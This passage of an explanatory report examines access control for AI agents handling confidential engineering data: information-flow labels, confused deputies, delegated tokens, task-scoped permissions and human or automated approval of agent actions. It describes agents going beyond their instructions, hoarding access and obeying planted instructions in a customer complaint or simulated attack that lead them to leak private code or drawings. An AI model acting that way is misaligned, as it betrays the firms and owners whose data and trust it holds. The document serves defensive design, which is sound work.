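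Brewer and Nash's rule for writing is stricter. If an analyst copied an oil company's figures into a bank's file, a colleague who worked for both the bank and a rival oil company could read them. They therefore forbid anyone who can read one company's undisguised data to write to another company's files. An analyst who has read two companies' files can write to neither, even if the companies don't compete. Under this rule, an agent that had read two customers' files could no longer write to any customer's files.

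The wall has to depend on each person's access history across all agents and sessions. Brewer and Nash define a user as a human being because, if each program had its own history, one person could read both rivals' data by using two programs. An engineer could do the same by running a separate agent on each carmaker's design and reading both sets of answers. An agent that several engineers share also needs its own history, since it could pass one carmaker's details to someone working for the other.

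Brewer and Nash also prove that a firm needs at least as many users as there are companies in its largest conflict class. A firm with five competing carmakers as clients therefore needs at least five engineers. Agents don't lower this minimum, because somebody still has to read what they produce.

### What search and memory carry over

Many agents find material through a search index, which stores copies or summaries of a firm's files. A permission-aware search returns only passages that the engineer asking may open. It has to filter out other passages before they reach the model, because a model told not to reveal them may fail to follow the instruction or may use their content in its answer without quoting it. The search has to check the engineer's permissions as well as the agent's, because the agent's may be wider.

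The index needs a current label for every passage. If an engineer leaves the Foundry compartment on Monday and the index doesn't update its permissions until Sunday, searches will return foundry data to that engineer for six more days.

Saved answers are a bigger problem. Say the agent files its explanation of the slow chip in a general project folder. The index then treats it as ordinary project material, so the search filter, working as designed, shows it to everyone on the project. Preventing this requires keeping the union label on every saved answer, and on anything the agent stores in its memory, wherever it goes.

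### When each piece is harmless

Giving a conclusion the union of its sources' labels doesn't protect it when the sources have no labels. A job advertisement for engineers who know a certain manufacturing process, a shipping record for test boards and a travel calendar may all be open to the whole firm. Together they may reveal which customer is about to launch which chip. That conclusion would have no label either, so the rules would allow anyone to read it.

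Security specialists call this problem "aggregation", and it is much older than AI agents. Putting such pieces together used to take a patient person with a reason to look, but an agent may do it while answering a routine question.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft for public comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organization should judge the sensitivity of material that an agent has combined, and how it can tell whether the user may see the result. The union rule answers much of the second question if the sources are labeled, but it cannot detect a combination that is more sensitive than its parts. NIST's planned project leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and gives them to a model to answer from, although that is an obvious place for aggregation.

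A firm can list some dangerous combinations of information in advance. It might decide that a customer's name together with a launch date counts as Customer data, and have software check answers for that pair. This catches only the combinations somebody thought of. Putting every piece of information that might contribute to a dangerous combination into a compartment would be worse, because much of the firm's ordinary business would end up there.

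### Removing labels safely

Starting a fresh session removes the label only if the system discards the old context, along with any memory and caches. Parkinson and colleagues call such labels "sticky" because they stay with a session after its access ends, as long as the material remains in the model's context.

In their simulated example, which uses invented numbers, a coding assistant works for somebody with 48 private repositories, and a planted instruction tells it to collect private code and publish it. One rule bars any session that has handled both untrusted text and private data from writing to a public repository. The assistant loses its access to the private code partway through and tries to publish about 15 minutes later. The system refuses because the session is still labeled as having handled both. Checking only the assistant's current access would have missed the danger.

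A new session doesn't help if the task needs the same files again, but splitting the task might. The agent that diagnosed the slow chip could hand over a single instruction, such as "shorten this path by 8%," and a new session with only the Core label could carry it out. But the instruction still has all three labels, so someone has to approve removing two of them.

That approval is a form of declassification, which Sandhu treats as an exception outside the normal model. Secret material may pass to a sanitizing step and from there to the public, but never directly to the public. At the chip firm, the reviewer should be an engineer with all three clearances, and the item under review should be small, because a reviewer can check a percentage quickly but can easily miss foundry figures in a two-page explanation. An expert could still infer something about the foundry's transistors from "8%",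 and much more from a hundred such answers.

Disguising which company data came from has a similar weakness. Brewer and Nash let everyone read disguised data, but they warn that there must be enough of it to stop readers from working out the source. A chip firm with three customers probably doesn't have enough data.

A firm could also run a separate agent for each compartment. Each agent keeps a single label and answers questions only from people with that clearance. This works well for tasks that stay within one compartment, which may be most of them. It would not have solved the slow chip problem, because the fault lay in how the three designs fit together. Any person or agent that combines the three agents' answers needs all three clearances.

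### How several agents' permissions combine

Agents are not separate if they share a folder or can message each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a method for finding such links. It draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads or the two can communicate directly, provided the resources involved are far enough apart in the company to matter. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it and the agents along its arrows may do.

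Parisel measures distance on a tree of the company's resources. If two resources' lowest shared branch is D steps below the top, their distance is 1/2^(2D+1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. With a factor of 1.75, the distance is about 0.05 between resources in different teams of one division (D = 2), about 0.22 between resources in different divisions (D = 1), and about 0.88 between resources in the company's two main branches (D = 0). The firm decides what distance is large enough for an arrow and how wide a span any one agent may have.

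In one of Parisel's invented examples, a requesting agent writes evidence that a deciding agent reads, and the deciding agent's approval releases material to the requester. Each agent has a span of about 0.22, well within the limit of 0.5. The method flags the pair anyway, because the requester can influence the decision on its own request. It also flags linked agents whose combined reach includes two areas that the firm wants to keep apart. The chip firm would have this problem if its Core and Foundry agents shared a folder. Reviewing one agent's permissions at a time could miss both cases.

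An arrow means that influence is possible, not that data has moved. For agents that message each other, the method also ignores any filters on the messages, so it may flag many harmless pairs. It needs an accurate map of the company's resources, and Parisel has tried it only on an imaginary company. Still, it suggests a simple improvement for the chip firm. A human reviewer could copy approved results from the Foundry agent's folder into a separate folder for the Core agent. The two agents would then share nothing directly, and the arrow between them would disappear.

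### The case for fewer compartments

Labels and reviews slow people down, and people who can't get their work done find ways around the rules. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, made this case against the military's classification system in a December 2004 report, *Horizontal Integration*. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) reports that some users were avoiding the system entirely. The military treated video from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected it with improvised practices. Staff also marked documents lower than they should have because lower markings made the documents easier to carry between meetings.

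JASON wanted the government to decide how many secret and top-secret documents the country could tolerate losing each year, and then to share as much as possible within that limit. The number has to be above zero, since every operation involves some risk. "We actually want to maximize information flow," JASON wrote. It proposed measuring the risk of each access in tokens. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, one token would stand for the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's on-screen access to one document, and riskier access would require more tokens.

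J. William Leonard, who oversaw the classification system at the time, broadly agreed with the criticism, according to The Washington Times (2004). But he saw a large difference between the battlefield and the Washington bureaucracy, and noted that agencies had gained more freedom to share in emergencies after September 11. Secrecy News adds that the report did not address how secrecy serves agencies' own interests or the obstacles to change. The underlying idea has lasted. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) notes that in March 2017 the office of the US intelligence director told agencies to manage risk when they classify information, an approach a commission had discussed in 1994.

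JASON's warning about workarounds applies to AI agents. If the approved agent can't finish the job, an engineer may paste the material into an unapproved one, and the firm will have no record of it.

Pricing each access is harder to apply to agents. JASON considered "soft access," a single display on a secure screen, less risky than a paper copy. An agent's reading is more like the paper copy, because the text goes to the model provider and may end up in a memory or an index. Agents also read far more than people do. If a firm runs 10,000 sessions a day and each opens 30 restricted files, that makes about 110 million reads a year. To lose no more than one file a year on average, the chance of a leak per read could be no higher than about one in 110 million. No firm can measure a risk that small, especially when one planted instruction could expose thousands of files at once.

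Compartments also rest on guesses about risk, as JASON could point out, though those guesses are unstated. But a firm has to guess only once per compartment. The CIA lost hacking tools that it had mostly kept outside compartments, which is also a warning against making access too open.

A firm that uses agents should therefore have few compartments and enforce them strictly. At the chip firm, the customer's and the foundry's data should have compartments, because other companies own the data and a leak could break a contract. Some of it may also be subject to export limits based on nationality, which a label can record. The case for a compartment is weaker for the processor core. If nearly every engineer works on it, a Core compartment keeps few people out, and an ordinary access list would do almost as well. Without a Core compartment, most coding sessions would have no compartment label,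 and the reviewers could spend their time on the few that do.

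## Whose authority should an agent act on?

An access list works only if the system can tell whose name to look up. When an engineer asks an agent to open a file, the system could check the engineer's name, the agent's or both. Some firms run the agent on a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Others let the agent use the employee's own login. A newer arrangement gives the agent its own identity, delegates some of the employee's authority to it and records both names.

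### Three arrangements compared

Suppose an agent at the pump company opens a drawing unrelated to its task. The security team wants to know how this happened and to cut off the access.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the log records | What the firm must revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything the account can open, whoever is asking | The account's name | The account's key, which also stops every other program that uses it |
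| Employee's own login | Everything the employee can open, including email | The employee's name | The employee's password and open sessions, which also locks the employee out |
| Separate identity with delegated authority | Only what both the agent and the employee may open, if the firm enforces this | Both names | The agent's authority to act for that employee, or the agent's whole identity |

A shared account is the quickest to set up. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team short of time that puts a purchasing agent on an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's spending rules, and the agent has also changed suppliers' bank details. Investigators have only chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs. An engineering firm could easily make the same mistake. If a dozen scripts and agents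 use one account, its name in the log doesn't show which of them acted, and replacing the key interrupts all twelve.

Borrowed logins are also common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes employees who give agents their credentials or run them on their own computer accounts. The log then doesn't show whether the employee or the agent acted. If the agent copies a drawing, the engineer can't prove it, and an engineer who copies one can blame the agent. Unlike a broad service account, a borrowed login limits the agent to what the employee can open, but that is usually far more than the task requires.

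NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. This takes more work because the firm has to register its agents and decide what each may do. Some older design tools may also be unable to record both the agent and its operator for one action. Separate identities are still the best of the three options for anything sensitive, because the firm can stop one agent without stopping anyone else.

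### The confused deputy

An agent on a shared account with wide access can easily become a confused deputy, which does things for people that their own permissions don't allow. Suppose the pump company runs one agent for all its engineers, on an account that can read every repository. An engineer on the pump team who isn't on the access list for the turbine repository could ask the agent to summarize the turbine controller's design, and the agent's account would let it read the files and answer.

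1. The agent requests the turbine files with the service account's key.
2. The repository server finds the service account on the access list and returns the files.
3. The agent writes a summary, and the engineer reads it.

The server enforced its access list correctly, but the engineer still learned the information the list was meant to protect. The log shows only that the service account read some turbine files, which it may do every day. The engineer may not have known that the repository was restricted.

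*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of users and resources. A confused deputy occurs when an agent opens a resource for a user and

- (user, resource) is not in R, but
- (agent, resource) is in R.

The framework fairly describes this as the agent's failure to recognize that it should act with the user's permissions. But a firm shouldn't rely on the model to recognize this, because it may misjudge who is allowed to see what, and a server can look that up.

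### The intersection rule

The standard remedy is to let the agent open only what both it and the requester may open. In set notation, the permissions for a request are P(agent) ∩ P(requester). For the engineer on the pump team, the rule gives these results:

| Resource | May the engineer open it? | May the agent open it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump repository | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Turbine repository | No | Yes | Refused |
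| The engineer's personnel file | Yes | No | Refused |

The server now refuses the turbine request, however the engineer words it. The agent also needs limits of its own, because no bug fix requires access to the personnel file. The firm should apply the rule separately to each kind of action. For example, an engineer might be allowed to merge changes into a product while the agent may only propose them.

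The rule doesn't check whether the engineer wanted a particular action. Planted text in a customer's complaint could lead the agent to email pump drawings to an outsider, and the rule would allow it if both the engineer and the agent have permission to read drawings and send email. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with a token that permits both reading documents and sending email, since nothing in the token forbids combining the two to leak a secret. The rule also doesn't help when an answer is more sensitive than the files behind it.

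### A delegated request, step by step

The intersection rule requires reliable proof of both identities. Most firms would build this on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of somebody's access without their password. The program receives a token and presents it with each request. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that unmodified OAuth pushes firms back toward the weaker arrangements. The agent either reuses the employee's token, which makes its actions look like the employee's, or carries a permanent key with broad access.

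An extension called token exchange avoids both. At the pump company, it could work like this:

1. The engineer signs in and asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent's software receives a token that identifies the engineer.
2. The agent obtains proof of its own identity. Under a standard called SPIFFE, each running program, or "workload," can have a cryptographic identity. Companion software called SPIRE checks what is running before it issues one, so the agent doesn't need a stored password.
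3. The agent sends both proofs to the firm's authorization server and asks to read the pump repository.
4. The server checks that this agent may act for this engineer and that each of them may read the repository. It then issues a new token that lasts ten minutes.
5. The agent presents the new token to the repository server, which verifies it, returns the files and logs both names.
6. If the agent needs more time, it returns to step 3 for another token.

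The new token identifies the engineer in its "sub" (subject) field and the agent in its "act" (actor) field. It also specifies which server may accept it, what it permits and when it expires.

The intersection rule takes effect in step 4, and the firm has to configure it. Token exchange lets the server record both parties but doesn't make it compare their permissions. Without the rule, an agent could therefore act as a confused deputy even though the server logs both parties.

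Ten minutes is only an example, but a short lifetime leaves a thief less time to use a stolen token. A ten-minute token stolen at a random moment works for another five minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a key that the firm replaces every 90 days. Each renewal also rechecks the engineer's access, so if the engineer loses access to the repository at 2:00, the agent loses it by 2:10.

Still, a thief with a stolen token can copy a whole repository in ten minutes. NIST therefore also recommends an extension that makes the agent prove, with each request, that it holds a private key matched to the token. A stolen token is useless without the key. This doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the agent itself, because the agent can use both the token and the key.

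Many agents reach repositories and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method for finding and calling them. Booth and colleagues note that MCP's authorization follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), that version makes the exchange more secure and new programs easier to register, but it doesn't change the rules for delegation and scope. Following MCP's authorization rules therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's access is narrow.

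An MCP server can also become a confused deputy. If it fetches files from the repository with a broad key of its own, the request no longer shows which engineer made it. The firm should have the MCP server do its own token exchange, which keeps the engineer's name attached to the request. MCP also lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, because an agent that collects an employee's password can impersonate the employee again.

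### What the log can prove

A log entry that names both the agent and the engineer shows that the agent opened a file while acting for the engineer, but not whether the engineer asked for that file or the agent opened it on its own. Two industry coalitions raised this problem in comments to NIST that Kotz summarizes, and they want records to distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did.

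A firm can partly address this by giving each session a number and storing that number with the engineer's request, every token and every log entry. Investigators can then compare what the agent opened with what the engineer asked for, but the request may be too vague to show whether the access was justified. For example, "Find out why the controller freezes" could justify opening almost anything in the pump repository.

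Such records lack common standards. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a separate NIST request about agent security, reports that three respondents called logging standards underdeveloped. A firm that buys agents from several vendors may have to combine the agents' logs itself.

### Scheduled jobs

A job that starts at 2 a.m. has no requester whose permissions the server can check. The firm could store the authority of the engineer who set up the job, but this requires a long-lived credential, and the job might keep running after the engineer changes teams. *AI Identity* describes a method that would let the identity system send an approval prompt to the engineer's phone instead. But the engineer is probably asleep, and NIST warns that people who receive too many such prompts start approving them without reading.

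It's better to give the job its own identity and a short, fixed list of resources. Bradshaw recommends that every agent have a named sponsor, and the sponsor can stand in for the missing requester. Before each run, the server would check that the sponsor still works at the firm and still has access to everything on the list. If either check fails, the job would stop until someone else takes responsibility for it.

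### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the engineer asks a planning agent for help, and the planner asks a build agent to fetch some files. If the build agent treats the planner as the requester, the server checks only the two agents' permissions, not the engineer's. If both agents can read the turbine repository, the engineer gets the turbine files even without permission to read them. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are especially vulnerable to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

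An agent's request has to carry the identity of the engineer it acts for. Token exchange can record the whole chain of agents, but *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a chain doesn't narrow the authority that passes along it. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent can even receive a token that grants more authority than an earlier agent in the chain held. The proposed solution is to enforce Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ at every handover, where Kᵢ is the authority of the i-th party in the chain. Each party can then pass on no more authority than it has.

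Some tokens can cryptographically enforce limits on an agent's authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called CAPMAS that uses Macaroons, which are tokens that let a holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. In such systems, a language model may help choose the initial permissions and may choose badly, but no later agent can widen them.

Strict narrowing can also block legitimate work. A planner with no repository access can't pass any on to the build agent, even though it may have called the build agent because it lacked that access. The firm might then give the planner broad access just so that it can delegate. A better design would separate the authority an agent may use from the authority it may only pass on. For example, the planner could carry the engineer's permission to read the pump repository in a token that works only for the build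 agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that older models of delegation already specify who may delegate, what they may delegate and how far.

Chains also make revocation harder, because agents can keep running after the planner that started them has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls these "orphaned instances." Ten-minute tokens limit the damage only if the authorization server stops renewing them for all agents whose chain includes the planner. To identify those agents, the firm needs a record of the full chain.

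### Requests from groups

Suppose six engineers share a chat channel with an agent, and one of them asks it a question. If the server checks only that engineer's permissions, the answer may reveal restricted material to the other five. If it checks everyone's, the agent may be able to open very little. For example, if the firm has ten repositories and each engineer independently has an 80% chance of being able to open any given one, the chance that all six can open it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The agent could then use only two or three of the ten on average. In a channel of 30 people, it could use practically none.

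Real teammates' permissions overlap more than this, so the loss would usually be smaller. The agent could also use the asker's permissions for private replies and post in the channel only what everyone there is allowed to read. Even then, someone who joins the channel later may be able to read old answers. South's 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, lists agents with several users among the cases that need robust authorization, along with recursive delegation and tasks that run while the user is away.

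### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is considering many of these questions but hasn't yet told firms how to answer them. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security practices, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They asked for comments by April 2 on how firms should identify agents, how agents can prove their authority, how to revoke their keys, and how to trace their actions to a human's authorization. They also asked how least privilege can work when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need.

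The paper proposes adapting existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. It also lists SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, which could help a firm remove an agent's accounts from all of them at once. Of the paper's three possible test cases, agents that develop and deploy software are the closest match to an engineering firm's needs. The project's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't cover an unfamiliar supplier's agent that requests drawings.

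*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk scheduled for November 10, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on them for its August post, in which it criticizes shared and permanent credentials, overly broad access, running agents on local user accounts, and too much reliance on human approval. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27. In the meantime, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

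The demonstration project is still only planned. Its page on the NCCoE site, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments." The page now uses "SI," for "super intelligence," in place of "AI." The center has released a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet published a draft project description. The practice guide promised in the concept paper would come after that.

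There is also little research on the subject. The July 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers under identity and credential delegation. One proves that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

Engineering firms can replace shared accounts and borrowed logins now, without waiting for NIST, because standards for separate identities and short-lived tokens already exist. Long chains of agents are harder to justify because products don't yet reliably narrow authority at each handover. Until they do, a firm would be wise to let an agent that handles restricted designs call other agents only when the repository server can still check the original requester's permissions.

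## How closely can permissions be fitted to a task?

A repository server can identify which engineer an agent is working for and still give the agent far more access than the job needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorized. The safest response is to keep agents away from anything valuable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies came close to recommending this in May 2026, when they advised against using agents for sensitive tasks or giving them broad or unrestricted access.

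Taken literally, that advice would bar an agent from the pump controller's source code. But much of the guidance concerns riskier work. The agencies ask for credentials issued just in time for high-impact actions, extra privileges that expire when each sub-task ends, and human approval before any step where a mistake would have serious consequences.

A firm could use such measures to grant sensitive access one task at a time. If it keeps 40 designs in separate repositories and the agent can open only the one it is working on, a hijacked agent can leak only that repository's design. The agencies' caution still applies to that design, because an access limit can't protect the files the task requires.

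### Why firms settled for job roles

The idea of limiting access to a single task is about 50 years old, but firms give people access by job role because changing permissions for every task takes too much work. If a firm has 500 engineers who each start ten tasks a day, and an administrator needs five minutes to set the permissions for each task, the work takes about 417 hours a day, or more than 50 full-time administrators. A role's permissions cover everything the job might require, so most of them go unused on most days.

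An agent's task arrives as written text, so software can read it and work out the permissions before the agent starts. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed a system that does this with three layers. The agent gets a permission only if all three allow it:

- The role ceiling is a fixed list of the most that an agent in a given department may hold.
- The task classifier is a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. It demands more confidence before granting a risky permission than a harmless one. It runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't argue for more access.
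- The forbidden combinations are fixed rules that remove one of two permissions that are dangerous together.

The system has 15 permissions, such as reading GitHub or sending external email, and each matches a credential that a firm could issue. High-risk permissions count for three points, medium-risk for two and low-risk for one, so an agent with all 15 has a weighted exposure of 31. If an engineer asks for a summary of a page on the internal wiki, the agent keeps its permission to read the wiki and loses the other twelve that the engineering role allows.

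A riskier-looking task would involve all three layers. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to look up failed restarts in the company's database and send the figures to a partner's web service.

| Stage | What happens | Permissions left | Weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | The agent has everything | 15 | 31 |
| Role ceiling | Engineering agents lose two permissions, including external email | 13 | 26 |
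| Task classifier | The agent keeps database reading and web requests | 2 | 6 |
| Forbidden combinations | The agent loses web requests, because it can read the database | 1 | 3 |

The agent can now collect the figures but not send them, so the engineer has to send them or get an exception. The rule is blunt but reasonable, because an agent that can read a database and contact any website can leak the database.

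### How well the layers worked

Noyan invented a software company with six departments and used a language model to write 600 tasks for its staff. A separate run of the model labeled each task with the permissions it needed, and a human reviewer who relabeled 60 of them agreed with nearly all of the model's labels. The tasks also exposed gaps in the company's rules. At first, 46 tasks needed permissions that the department's role didn't allow, and most of these were reasonable requests. Revising the policy and the permission ceilings reduced the number to three. A real firm would probably find similar gaps and should look for them before blocking anything.

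Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports the September test. The classifier was trained on 500 of the tasks, and the results below come from the other 100.

| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
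| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

These percentages assume that every agent would otherwise have all 15 permissions, so they overstate how much the layers would help at most firms. A fairer comparison starts with the role ceiling already in place, and the classifier still removes 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

A more accurate classifier wouldn't reduce the risk much further. The average task keeps about 4.9 of the 31 points, and only about 0.5 of those come from permissions it doesn't need. The remaining problem is that the permissions are too broad. Database reading alone accounts for 34% of the unneeded risk, and Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is. Engineering firms would have to split code access the same way, because the list's single permission for reading GitHub would let an agent fixing a pump read the turbine repository.

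Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for deploying the design. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they needed, and at least 90% of the permissions granted should be correct, averaged across the 15 types. No setting met both conditions, and at the standard setting, 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a general-purpose model that saw only six examples, the figure was 11%, but it granted more permissions that tasks didn't need. Newer models may improve on both results.

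A firm can test the system before letting it block any tasks. In what Noyan calls observe-only mode, agents keep their role's permissions while the system logs every use it would have refused. After a month, the firm would know how often the classifier was wrong about the firm's own work, which matters more than its error rate on an invented company's work.

The rules forbidding certain pairs of permissions added nothing to the result because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier to see whether the rules would help as a backup. They cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% of engineering's legitimate tasks and 31% of the data department's. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission of the pair, but the role included both. A system that waited until an agent tried to use both would have allowed those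 56 tasks, although nobody has tested that version.

### Descriptions that mislead or leave things out

All 600 tasks were honest requests, so the test did not measure how the classifier would handle an attack. This is a serious gap because the system relies almost entirely on the classifier, which is also the easiest layer to fool. Anyone who can influence the task description may be able to make the classifier grant too many permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the same concern about PAuth, another system that derives permissions from the wording of a task.

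The pump company could show the classifier only what the engineer typed and withhold the complaint, because an outsider wrote it. But a request like "fix the problem in this complaint" doesn't identify the systems involved, even if the complaint does. The firm could ask engineers to name the product and repository themselves, which takes a few seconds. If an attacker fools the classifier anyway, the role ceiling and the forbidden combinations still apply.

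Even an honest description may leave out something the task will need. An agent investigating a fault might start with the issue tracker, then need to read the code, and then need to run it to reproduce the bug. A classifier that sees only the original request can't predict all of these needs. It can grant too little access and interrupt the work, or grant so much that the limit hardly differs from the role ceiling.

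### Letting access grow and shrink

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" for tasks like this. The agent starts with little access and can temporarily get more within limits set by its owner. All additional access expires. In their example, read access lasts at most an hour and write access at most 20 minutes. The access an agent holds uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how much of the budget each option would use before choosing.

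The price depends on what the access allows and on what the session has already touched. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the formula is:

cost per minute = (total weight of borrowed access) ÷ (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The three parts of the combination are untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate outside. If the session has one part, the agent pays 1.5 times the basic price. If it has two, the agent pays three times the basic price and can't buy the third part.

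Suppose an agent that has read public bug reports has to fix a failing build in a public repository. The reports count as untrusted text, so reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the repository adds the second part, so both together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. In Parkinson and colleagues' illustration, the agent reads for six minutes and then has both kinds of access for six more. The surcharge raises the price of having both to 14 units a minute, so the total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and given the agent write access for 20 minutes instead of six.

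Nobody has shown that a real agent would be this thrifty. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time. Those agents saw no prices, so the study doesn't show whether prices would reduce this overuse. An agent could also ignore the prices, or spend so little that it fails to finish the job.

For trade secrets, the budget has a more basic weakness because it limits how long an agent has access, not how much harm it can do. In the simulated attack on a coding assistant, the session's sticky labels prevented publication, but the budget still let the assistant hold eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to copy them all. The budget was useful in one way, because it led to a single request to the owner for 22 more repositories in the middle of a task that involved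 only summarizing bug reports. An owner who reads such a request can easily recognize it as wrong.

### Do people read what they approve?

Task-based limits work only if people take the resulting permission requests seriously. The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

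In an experiment described in the August post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one requesting approval for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers at work may be more careful. But the drop is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them.

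Developers' own accounts support this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The first figure is probably too high, because people tend to overstate their diligence.

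Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. This may be because heavier users hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts, but the finding gives little support for awareness training.

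Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect. Some cases fell into both groups. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains.

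In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sometimes exceeded its instructions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some first set rules of "allow," "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things.

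The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. Engineers might do better, but a firm shouldn't count on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators to decide when an agent needs approval. Yan's evidence suggests that designers should also choose "never" for any action they want to prohibit.

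### Replacing the reviewer with a model

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Reading files and editing files within the project don't need a check, because they change nothing or are easy to undo. For riskier actions, a classifier compares the agent's planned action with the user's request. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a file can't reach the classifier directly.

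In the March figures, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

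Auto mode did much better than people in the August experiment, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption, but it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

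An automated check is probably safer than a tired engineer for routine commands. People may still do well on rare and important decisions if they can answer the question put to them. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many probably just wanted a different approach, but they must have read the plans to know that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which users decide once on a whole plan instead of on every step, as well as prompts for one specific extension of access.

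In Noyan's test, 23% of tasks lost a needed permission, which may be less of a problem than it looks. If each affected task lacks only one permission, an engineer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would get about five requests for extra access, which is few enough to read. The same error rate would be much worse for scheduled jobs, which run when nobody is there to answer.

### The rule of two

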